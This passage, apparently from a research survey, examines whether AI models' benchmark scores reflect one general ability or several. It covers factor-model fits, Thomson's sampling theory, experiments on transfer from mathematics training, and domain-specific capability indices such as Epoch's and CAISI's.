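The bifactor model fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the random draws. But with thousands of AI models, even a trivial improvement would be statistically significant, so shuffling the questions among the benchmarks is a better check. Shuffling lowers the bifactor model's CFI from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single-factor model's 0.76, so nearly half of its advantage on this index remains when the benchmark labels are meaningless. On RMSEA, shuffling removes about nine tenths of the advantage. The benchmark labels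 therefore carry real information, but less than the raw comparison suggests.

The researchers also looked for pairs of questions that remained correlated after they had accounted for the factors, and found some under all six structures. Questions from different benchmarks were generally more strongly related than the structures predicted, so something else must link them, perhaps a shared answer format or a skill that no single benchmark isolates. The main exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose questions were less closely related than predicted.

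### What the predictive scores reward

Given a correct and an incorrect answer, the bifactor model ranks the incorrect one higher about 5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a one-factor model. A model with independent factors does as well as the bifactor model, even though it leaves out every correlation between benchmarks.

The independent structure can tie without a general factor because it predicts a model's answer to a mathematics question from the model's mathematical ability, which it estimates from the model's other mathematics answers. A general factor would matter if a model had no mathematics scores, because the model's results on other benchmarks would then be the only guide. This test doesn't cover that case, in which the independent structure could predict only the average.

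Differences in question difficulty also raise every AUC in the table. On average, models answered 12% of the MATH Level 5 questions correctly, compared with 49% of the BBH questions. A structure that used only question difficulty would put many pairs in the right order, so a high AUC doesn't mean that a structure captures much about how AI models differ.

The poor predictions of the two correlated structures are harder to explain. *AI Cartography* warns that flexible structures can overfit by fitting chance features of the data. But the correlated-factors model has only nine more values to estimate than the higher-order model, with fifteen correlations in place of six loadings. With thousands of AI models in the data, nine extra values should not make predictions so much worse. It is also hard to reconcile the correlated-factors model's median AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, with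 its median error, which is the same as the higher-order model's. A problem in how the software estimated or scored these structures seems at least as likely as overfitting.

This weakens the argument against the correlated bifactor model, which fits best. The researchers preferred the ordinary bifactor model because it balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation, which is reasonable for a working model. The evidence against a single factor doesn't depend on this choice.

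### How distinct the domains are

A factor model can include a separate ability for every benchmark without measuring each one well. In the bifactor model, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The specific factors for IFEval and MATH Level 5 reached 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four benchmarks were all below 0.30. These figures come from small sets of questions, and reliability would be higher with the full benchmarks. Still, once general ability is removed, much more remains to be measured in instruction following and mathematics than in the tests of knowledge and reasoning.

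The IFEval factor also seems to measure a real skill. Models whose developers had set them up with a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, scored much higher on it but slightly lower on general ability. A factor that captured only noise would probably not follow a training choice so closely.

Sharma and colleagues found much less evidence of separate domains in Humanity's Last Exam. They described each of 428 questions from the exam by which of 29 AI models had answered it correctly, and used principal component analysis to find the three main ways in which these patterns differ. If mathematics and history drew on different abilities, the mathematics questions should cluster apart from the history questions. But subject labels accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in the three components.

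The 3.5% figure is well within the range of chance, so it does not mean that domain differences explain 3.5% of performance. Simulations of models with a single ability averaged 3.1%, and only one in twenty exceeded 4.2%. After the researchers removed the general factor, questions from the same subject were also no more closely related than questions from different subjects.

The researchers also simulated 29 models with two or three separate abilities, each covering a group of subjects, and counted how often the test detected them.

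| True correlation between the abilities | How often the subject-label test detects them |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% |
| 0.8 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

The test would usually have detected separate abilities if they correlated at 0.8 or less, so these groups of subjects are unlikely to have clearly separate abilities. If the abilities correlated at 0.9, the test would have missed them about two times in three. Even at that correlation, two models with the same general ability could differ in ways that might matter to someone choosing between them.

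One of the study's four statistics did differ significantly from what a single ability would produce. The researchers ranked the models by accuracy in each subject and found a median correlation of 0.43 between the subjects' rankings. Simulations with a single ability gave 0.68 on average and 0.43 or lower only 0.6% of the time. With four statistics tested, the chance of at least one result this extreme under a single ability is no more than about 2.4%.

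A median of 0.43 is typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but the subject-label test would almost certainly have detected abilities that distinct. So an explanation with one ability for each group of subjects doesn't fit either. Abilities that cut across subjects, such as careful calculation and recall of obscure facts, might explain both results. The simulations included no such abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that tests based on subject labels would miss them.

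The study is also narrow. It uses only the exam's multiple-choice questions without images, about a fifth of the total, and none requires a model to carry out a long task. The questions measure ability most precisely for models near the middle of the sample, and much less precisely for the two or three strongest. A finding that chemistry and history questions draw on similar abilities is therefore weak evidence about whether hacking draws on them too, or about how the best models differ.

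A much larger sample can show finer differences between subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 4,272 AI models' answers to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects of MMLU. They estimated an ability for each subject, with a penalty for departing from a general ability shared by all subjects. With no penalty, the abilities are estimated separately, and with an infinite penalty, they are all the same. The researchers used cross-validation to test how well different penalties predicted answers left out of the fit, and a value between the two extremes worked best.

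The result is a strong general ability with a few clear exceptions. These are some of the subjects, with the share of variance in each ability that the general ability accounts for:

| Subject | Share of variance explained | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 100% | 1.00 |
| High school chemistry | 99% | 0.98 |
| High school physics | 82% | 0.91 |
| Abstract algebra | 71% | 0.85 |
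| Global facts | 67% | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 44% | 0.44 |

In the typical subject, general ability accounts for about 99% of the variance, so a separate score would add almost nothing. In college mathematics it accounts for less than half. (Mathematics also had the weakest link to overall ability among the four larger domains of Humanity's Last Exam, although that difference was within the range of chance.)

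These figures probably overstate how similar most subjects are. The penalty pulls subject abilities towards the general one and can make them coincide, which may be why psychology reaches 100%. Noise has the opposite effect in hard subjects, where many models do little better than guessing. But college and high school mathematics and physics all depart from general ability in a similar direction, as one would expect if models differ in quantitative skill. That skill is not uniform, since abstract algebra and college mathematics lie at opposite ends of a second dimension.

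### The effect on rankings

Xie and colleagues used the same data to rank the models by general ability twice, once with the flexible version and once with the version that forces every subject to share one ability. The two rankings correlated at 0.94, but 271 models ranked more than 1,000 places lower in the single-ability version, and their median rank dropped from 234th to 1,399th.

The fall happens because the single-ability model handles poorly those questions on which AI models don't rank in their usual order. If AI models that are weak overall do well on certain mathematics questions, success on those questions looks unrelated to ability, and the fit gives them no weight. The single-ability model gave no weight to 30% of the questions, compared with about 20% in the flexible version. AI models that had done particularly well on those questions then lost credit for them.

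A plain average of subject scores agreed slightly better with the flexible ranking, at 0.96, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 models. An average counts every subject, whereas fitting a single ability, though more sophisticated, can discard the questions that would have revealed an unusual strength.

It is unclear whether those models deserved their high ranks. Most of the flexible version's top 20 belong to one series of little-known models, whose results leaderboard users had already questioned. If their developers trained them on the test questions, the single-ability model's lower ranks for them would be justified. But Qwen2-72B, an official model from a major developer, also fell from 17th to 734th. A better statistical fit cannot show whether a model is strong in a subject or has memorised the answers.

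*AI Cartography* also found that two rankings can agree overall but differ at the top. Its ranking by general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. That ranking also takes account of each model's size, tuning and contributor, so the general factor alone didn't cause the difference at the top. Even so, a high correlation between two overall scores is poor evidence that the same model would rank first on both.

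### Humans and AI models on the same axes

The samples above contain only AI models, which tend to find the same things easy. Including people makes it much harder to explain the results with a single ability. Graduates in science and technology score 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while skilled people without training in the field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can rank people above those models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA Diamond.

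The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from September 2026, uses a multidimensional item response model. It places AI models on the same axes as nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Each axis is named after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | How the best AI models compare with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average humans, below experts |
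| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA and FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the defining tests on recent models |

To compare versions, the analysts predicted each score from the others and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the version gave to the actual scores. A higher total means better predictions. The final version beat the others by these amounts:

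| Version | Shortfall against the final version |
|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes | 191 ± 14 |
| Four axes without the extra assumptions | 107 ± 18 |

The gain over one axis is about thirty times its margin of error, and most of it comes from the additional axes rather than the extra assumptions. The gain is also too large to come mainly from the human data, which includes only about 50 scores. Several abilities therefore also seem to help predict AI models' scores, although the analysts did not compare the versions without human data.

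However, the test may be easy. The data include GPQA Diamond and separate scores for its biology and chemistry questions, so when the analysts leave one of these out, a closely related score often remains. They also treat the same AI model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate test-takers, and one version's score is much easier to predict when the data include the score of a very similar version. The gain would probably be smaller for a newly released model or an unfamiliar benchmark.

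The bigger problem is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The analysts therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and that a committee is at least as good as one of its members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last, though strong data can override this.

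With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes. But four runs placed the human groups differently, as well as 18 older or small AI models on the agentic axis. These four described the scores as well as the other six, so the data give no reason to prefer either set. The choice greatly affects comparisons with people. In six runs, the best models had probably passed average humans on fluid intelligence, but in the other four they had not. Those four also put the human groups much lower on the agentic axis, with AI models due to pass all of them soon. The positions of the most advanced AI models relative to one another hardly changed.

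The prediction results strongly favour more than one axis, but what the axes are and where people fall on them are much less certain. The assumption about new releases calls for particular caution. If a developer releases a model that is better at science but worse at agentic work, and few agentic scores exist, the fit will tend to estimate an improvement in both.

### Predicting scores on new tasks

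Leaving out scattered scores tests whether a statistical model can fill gaps in a table. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model often has to predict how it will do on a task that was not in the table, which is harder.

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, were an early attempt to predict results from several abilities. Ordinary scaling laws relate an AI model's performance to quantities such as its number of parameters and the amount of training data. As Kearns explains, the observational version replaces these quantities with abilities inferred from published scores. Principal component analysis first compresses each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers. A formula fitted to existing models then uses those numbers to predict performance on a new task.

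Principal component analysis of benchmark scores is practical because the analyst can use models that other people have already trained and tested. Kearns objects that model size affects scores on almost every benchmark, so the first component is mostly a substitute for the number of parameters. Kearns also objects that the method finds components that explain as much variance as possible, including errors specific to the benchmarks analyzed. Components that fit those benchmarks very closely may therefore transfer poorly to a new one.

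Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model in which size influences abilities, abilities influence scores, and each score also has its own measurement error. Suppose a large model scores 70 in mathematics, where models of its size usually score 75, and a small model scores 40, where models of its size usually score 30. The large model is better at mathematics, but the small one is better than its size would suggest. A general factor mostly captures the first fact, while a statistical model that accounts for size separately can also capture the second.

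On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this approach fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on indices that reward simplicity, and it removed the dominant factor that tracked model size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original distribution more accurately than observational scaling laws. This is encouraging evidence that the abilities carry over to new tasks. But observational scaling laws also use several abilities, so the result mainly concerns how to estimate them. The data also came from open models answering sets of questions, which is very different from, for example, an advanced model trying to break into a network.

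Removing the size factor doesn't make a general score useless. Model size helps predict raw scores, so a factor that tracks size will often predict them well. Specific abilities matter more when an analyst compares models of similar size or wants to know what a particular kind of training has changed.

### When one ability predicts nearly as well

Simulations by Xie and colleagues roughly indicate how similar domains must be for one ability to be enough. The researchers simulated 100 AI models and 18 domains, each with 50 to 100 questions, and varied how far the domains departed from a common ability. A single ability estimated the models' domain abilities about as well as the flexible method when even the most distinct domain had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the common ability, but did substantially worse once that correlation fell to about 0.95.

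Estimating each domain on its own did worse than the flexible method at every level tested, even when the most distinct domain correlated at only 0.87. With 50 to 100 questions per domain, results from the other domains still contained useful information.

The range of AI models tested also affects how well a single ability seems to explain and predict results. Suppose cybersecurity scores are the sum of general ability and a separate skill with a standard deviation of 6 points, with no measurement error.

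| Sample | Standard deviation of general ability | Variance explained by general ability | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new models, small and large | 20 points | 92% | 6 points |
| Only the most advanced models | 4 points | 31% | 6 points |

A single ability's prediction errors are the same size in both samples, even though it seems to predict very well in the first and poorly in the second. An error of 6 points hardly matters when an evaluator is comparing an old, small model with the latest one. Among the most advanced models, however, that error is larger than the typical difference in general ability, so which model scores higher in cybersecurity depends largely on the separate skill.

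Estimating one ability may also be better when an AI model has very few scores. Three general-knowledge scores cannot determine four abilities, so the estimates from a four-ability statistical model will depend partly on its assumptions. A one-ability statistical model gives cruder predictions but needs less data. The evaluator can then test the AI model directly in any domain where an error would be serious.

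## Why scores on different tasks rise together

A statistical model can show that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, but not why. The rival explanations predict nearly the same correlations. Their predictions differ when a developer trains an AI model in an unusual way, for example on mathematics alone.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that one underlying ability grows with scale, meaning a model's size and the amount of training it gets. Kearns notes that the comprehension factor Burnell and colleagues found correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size accounts for about half of the variance in that factor. *One Capability or Many?* reports that in Kearns's own analysis, a factor that tracked size explained 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. These figures don't show that size raises a single ability, because a larger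 model may simply learn more of many separate skills.

Developers may instead be training many separate skills at the same time. Customers want a model that can write, program and do arithmetic, so a company with more money and data improves all three with each release. Scores then rise together even if progress in one skill doesn't improve the others, much as they would if release date were the only thing linking two benchmarks.

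Tasks may also share component skills. Solving an equation and fixing a program both require a model to work in steps, keep track of quantities and check the result. Training on one would then help with the other to the extent that they use the same skills.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which could also explain why scores rise together. Another possible reason is that developers know which benchmarks are popular and can train for all of them.

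Suppose a developer trains a model only on mathematics and its maths score rises by 10 points.

| Explanation | Coding score | Score on an unusual task that nobody trains for |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Rises by a similar amount | Rises |
| Separate skills trained at the same time | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Shared component skills | Rises if coding uses the skills that improved | Rises only if the task uses those skills |
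| Benchmarks chosen or optimised alike | Rises if the two benchmarks are similar | Hardly changes |

More than one explanation can be partly true, and a real model might land between the rows.

### Thomson's sampling theory

The idea of shared components is more than a century old. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used it to attack Spearman's theory of general intelligence. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that he had realised by 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) describes how he began with dice experiments and later pictured the mind as a large pool of small components, which he called bonds. In his model, each test uses a random selection of these bonds.

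Suppose AI models have *N* independent skills, each with a variance of 1 across models. Each task uses any given skill with probability *p*, and a model's score on a task is the sum of its levels in the skills the task uses.

A task uses about *pN* skills. They are independent, so their variances add up and the score has a variance of about *pN*. Two tasks have about *p* × *p* × *N* skills in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, which is therefore about *p*²*N*. The expected correlation is

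*p*²*N* / √(*pN* × *pN*) = *p*

Suppose there are 1,000 independent, equally variable skills, and each task uses any given skill with probability *p* = 0.7. Each task then uses about 700 skills and shares about 490 of them with any other task, so scores on two tasks have a correlation of about 490/700, or 0.7. In a suite of ten such tasks, the first principal component accounts for 73% of the variance. Several surveys of real AI models found about the same share, but this example has no single general ability.

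Tasks can also use different shares of the skills. If one task uses a share *p*₁ and another uses *p*₂, their expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂), so tasks that use 90% and 40% of the skills correlate at 0.6. A single general factor with loadings of √0.9 and √0.4 gives the same correlation. One factor would therefore fit Thomson's tasks almost perfectly in a confirmatory factor analysis.

This depends on there being many skills. With ten skills and seven per task, two tasks can share from four to seven skills, so their correlation can be anywhere from 0.57 to 1, and further factors could appear by chance. With 1,000 skills and exactly 700 per task, about 95% of the correlations are within 0.02 of 0.7.

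Tredoux objects that Thomson only gave general ability another name. In Tredoux's view, each bond is a small piece of general ability because it can contribute to any test, and the share *p* serves as a loading. The objection is partly right. In the example, a model's total across all 1,000 skills correlates with its score on each task at √0.7, or about 0.84, just as a general factor would. But a developer can improve some of those skills without improving the others, which would be impossible if they were a single ability.

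Tredoux's objection about coordination is harder to answer. The steps in a complex problem depend on one another, so something has to coordinate them, whereas Thomson's bonds simply add up. Likewise, an AI model can have every skill a long task requires and still fail by using them in the wrong order.

Two later theories also explain correlated scores without assuming a single general ability. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* proposes mutualism, the theory that mental processes help one another develop, as when better reading helps a child learn arithmetic. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but distinguishes two kinds of component. Tests draw on several general processes that control attention and on processes specific to each domain, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021)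 explains. When Kovacs and Conway simulated scores on this basis, a higher-order model with a general factor fitted them, although the simulation included no general ability.

### Correlation and transfer

More correlations of the same kind would not settle whether scores rise together because of one general factor or many separate skills. *Measuring mental capacity* finds Thomson's and Spearman's theories statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking instead at the shape the scores form when plotted against each other. If one factor lay behind two tests, everyone's expected scores would fall on a straight line, while thousands of separate skills would allow any combination. But real scores also contain noise, which would scatter them off the line even if there were only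 one factor.

Correlations are even weaker evidence about transfer, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another. Suppose a maths task and a coding task each use 700 of the 1,000 skills and share 490. Their scores have a correlation of 0.7 across existing models, but the effect of training on the coding score depends on which skills it raises. If training raises all 700 maths skills equally, the coding score rises by 70% as much as the maths score. If it raises only the 210 maths skills that coding doesn't use, the coding score doesn't change. If it raises only the shared skills, both scores rise equally.

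### Epoch's deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that are good at many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

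AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else, which fits a contingent world. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which looks more like a deep world. The difference matters for forecasts because in a contingent world, broad progress would continue only as long as developers could afford to pay for each improvement.

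Epoch argues that benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, and this is true of the correlations between them. "Claudiness", which Epoch counts as weak evidence for the contingent world, is evidence against a completely deep one, where no developer could specialise. But one would also expect Claudiness if agentic work and mathematics shared only some skills, a possibility that Epoch's two extremes don't cover.

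Epoch gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including simulated work environments for individual industries. They would have little reason to do this if training on more mathematics could improve everything. Epoch admits, though, that practice in one industry might carry over very well to others, in which case we could infer little from the spending.

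It also proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and testing whether its scores follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make surprising weaknesses look more common than they are. The shape puzzles that barely correlated with standard benchmarks were a test of roughly this kind, but only ten models were tested on them. Even a strong correlation would only be evidence against fully separate skills. It could not show whether models have one general ability or several widely shared components, because either would raise the score on the unusual benchmark. To distinguish between those two explanations, researchers have to change a model's training and see what else changes.

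### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model and kept only if the answer was correct. They trained another by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the answer is right.

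| Average score | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores. RL also improved scores on the other two groups of tasks, while SFT more than halved the average on everyday tasks. After SFT, the score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and the score for spotting false statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A single ability cannot easily explain why SFT raised the mathematics score by 22 points but lowered the everyday-task score by 25.

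About two thirds of the RL gain in the second row comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A later study measured the same base model at 54.3 on ACPBench, so the original 10.7 may mostly reflect how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers. The average of the other three tests still rises substantially after RL, from 36.6 to 46.2, but barely changes after SFT, reaching only 37.5.

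Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in models that other people had trained. All nine SFT models had negative transfer to tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six RL models had positive transfer. The models also differed in their data and starting points, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

One reason for the difference may be that SFT changes a model more. The researchers compared which words each model preferred before and after training. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, RL changed the ranking of 14 words or word fragments, while SFT changed 158. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which suit a long maths solution better than an email. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that RL on mathematics preserved a more even set of skills than SFT did, but RL's gains outside mathematics were limited.

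### The same data on a different model

The later study, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used nearly the same maths data on Qwen3-14B-Base and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen, RL | Gemma, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | +18.8 | +2.5 | +48.7 | +5.5 |
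| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 | −21.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench | Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |

SFT again did more damage, but RL also caused losses, and on three of these benchmarks it moved the two models in opposite directions. Gemma's four maths scores rose by only 2 points on average, so there was little improvement to transfer to other tasks, and some of its smaller changes may be noise.

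The two studies disagree even when both use Qwen as the base model. In the earlier study, Qwen followed instructions slightly better after RL (69.2 to 70.0), but in the later one it got worse (66.2 to 59.6). The later study trained for 200 steps and the earlier one for 140. Differences like this are a good reason not to rely much on the exact size of any one gain or loss.

Some of the score drops after SFT may not reflect lost ability. Both SFT models scored zero on a science benchmark where they had previously scored 42% and 37%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to erase everything a model knows about science. More likely, the models stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring accepted, or wrote so much that they hit the length limit, but the benchmark score alone can't distinguish these problems from real forgetting.

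Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL raises scores on new tasks that need methods it has made more common, and lowers scores on those that need methods it has made rare. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by method and found that the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one programming question, the base model used three methods in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time. Thomson's theory can't explain why RL would lower some scores, because it assumes that improving a skill can only help. A fuller account of AI models needs to include both shared skills and competition between methods.

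### Training on other domains

Mathematics might be an unusually good or bad source of transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train three versions of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one on 40,000 maths problems, one on 40,000 coding problems, and one on 40,000 questions that required knowledge of other subjects, then tested all three on 16 benchmarks.

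The maths version improved at mathematics and coding but got worse on questions about law, finance and medicine. Its maths scores rose by 3.1 points on average, and its scores outside mathematics fell by 1.8. The coding version also got worse on the knowledge questions. These results fit the idea that tasks share component skills, since maths and coding problems both have strict rules and definite steps. The third version is harder to explain, because it trained on knowledge questions but got worse at them while improving at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that the knowledge subjects have too little in common for practice in some to help with others.

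They conclude that limited transfer doesn't depend on the base model, because the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was also about 5 points for a Llama model. But that model's scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. The same gap can therefore occur whether training helps or harms other domains.

Transfer can also run mostly one way. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised its score on a maths benchmark by about 20 points. Training on other domains raised science scores less, and logic and puzzle scores hardly at all. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show this asymmetry. The model had probably already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and practice at answering almost any kind of problem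 may have been enough to get it to use that knowledge.

The most direct evidence of shared components comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles and no mathematics. After training, the model could solve a larger share of hard maths problems at least once in many attempts. Imitating puzzle solutions had taught it habits such as planning, checking and backtracking, which it then used in mathematics. Ordinary RL made its calculations longer and more careful but left it less likely to backtrack from a failing approach. A reward for novelty preserved some of this backtracking and improved transfer. The study covers one base model, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis of habits does not prove what caused each success.

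Newer results also weaken the simple contrast between RL and SFT. *ROSS* (2026) retrained a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on its own attempts at maths problems. The model improved on every coding and instruction-following benchmark tested, and plain SFT on its successful attempts improved those scores even more. The harm in the earlier experiments may therefore come from imitating another model's style rather than from imitation itself.

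For agents, transfer also depends on the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found better transfer from environments that provide more information and require more planning. Letting the model reason step by step during RL also helped it keep its performance in unfamiliar domains.

These experiments rule out the extreme versions of both of Epoch's worlds. Improvement in one domain often spreads to others, but unevenly, and sometimes performance in other domains gets worse. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of scale, because they changed only the last stage of training in models much smaller than the most advanced ones. A larger model with more training before that stage might still improve in all domains together.

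### How targeted training affects an overall score

When transfer is weak, a developer can greatly change a model's performance in one domain without much effect on its overall score. Cheng and colleagues grouped their 18 benchmarks into four domains. After SFT on mathematics, Qwen's average changed by +26 points in mathematics, −9 in coding, −10 in knowledge and planning, and −25 in general tasks. With the four domains weighted equally, its overall score fell by about 4 points. Someone who saw only the overall score would miss one of the largest improvements in the study.

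An overall score can also hide a large gain in a dangerous domain. Suppose a suite has five equally weighted domains, and extra training raises a model's cybersecurity score by 30 points and lowers each of the other four by 5. The overall score rises by only 2 points. If the suite left out cybersecurity, the overall score would fall by 5.

If transfer is strong, a model could become better at hacking when its developer was only trying to improve its programming. The maths experiments did not measure hacking, so they can't show how likely this is. A developer would have to test for hacking ability after each major round of training, including rounds unrelated to cybersecurity.

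## How models with similar overall scores differ by domain

If developers can raise a model's scores in one domain without raising them in others, some models with the same overall score should have different capability profiles. Ties are common among the leading models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in September 2026 on both the company's general index and its index of coding agents. To determine whether two such models differ in a domain such as mathematics, an evaluator needs domain scores on a common scale and estimates of their error.

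### Domain scores from the Epoch index

Epoch AI publishes versions of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for mathematics and software engineering, using the same formula as the general index. For each version, it keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only each model's capability, using that model's results on benchmarks in the domain. The general index already includes benchmarks from both domains, so these versions don't need extra ones, unlike the cyber version.

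If a maths benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a general ECI of 155 should score 62% on it. The formula predicts 73% for a capability of 160, so if the model scores 73% and does similarly well on other maths benchmarks, its maths ECI is 160. This means it is as good at maths as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. The general score includes the maths results, so the model's level on everything else must be below 155, or about 153 if maths supplied a quarter of the evidence.

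These scores can't show whether AI is progressing faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because the method makes every domain seem to advance at the same pace. Suppose maths ability rises by two points whenever general capability rises by one. Scores on maths benchmarks then climb quickly as general capability rises, and the general fit attributes this to the benchmarks by giving them steeper slopes. Because Epoch then keeps those slopes fixed, a model that is 10 points ahead of an older one on the general index also comes out about 10 points ahead in maths, not 20.

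If one model or family suddenly improves in maths, the jump still appears as a difference between its maths and general scores, because the slopes and difficulties describe the usual relationship between general capability and maths scores. If every developer's models made the same jump, though, later fits would estimate the benchmarks to be easier, which would hide much of the improvement.

Epoch describes rescaling the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have the same fixed values as in the general index. If it does this within each domain, those two models' scores can't show domain-specific strengths or weaknesses. An unusually good maths performance by GPT-5 would then lower the maths scores of other recent models.

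### Claude models in mathematics and software

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that Anthropic's Claude models did better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than their general scores implied. The software advantage had lasted through most generations. The weakness in maths seemed to be shrinking, and the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The scores are relative to other AI models, so a Claude model with a low maths score could still be much better at maths than most people.

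Later models fit this profile less well. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Epoch AI gave it a general score of 159 and a software score of 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Fable 5 had 161 on both. Even the 2-point gap between Opus 5's scores is doubtful, because its general score had risen to 161.6 by 1 September, when Epoch AI gave it a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7.

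The change in mathematics looks larger. Fable 5 scored 88% on the second version of FrontierMath's hardest tier and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, though possibly on the first version.

Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 in maths may reflect its higher general capability. In September, it was also 3.8 points ahead on the general index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, a lead of that size would raise a score from 75% to 87%. The old weakness in maths seems to have gone, but this result doesn't show that maths has become a particular strength.

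### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, provides a more detailed profile. V4 Pro is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from a Chinese company, and the other three models are American. These are CAISI's results, with the models in order of overall capability:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
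|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% (imputed) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench | 41% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | – | 46% | 63% | 79% |
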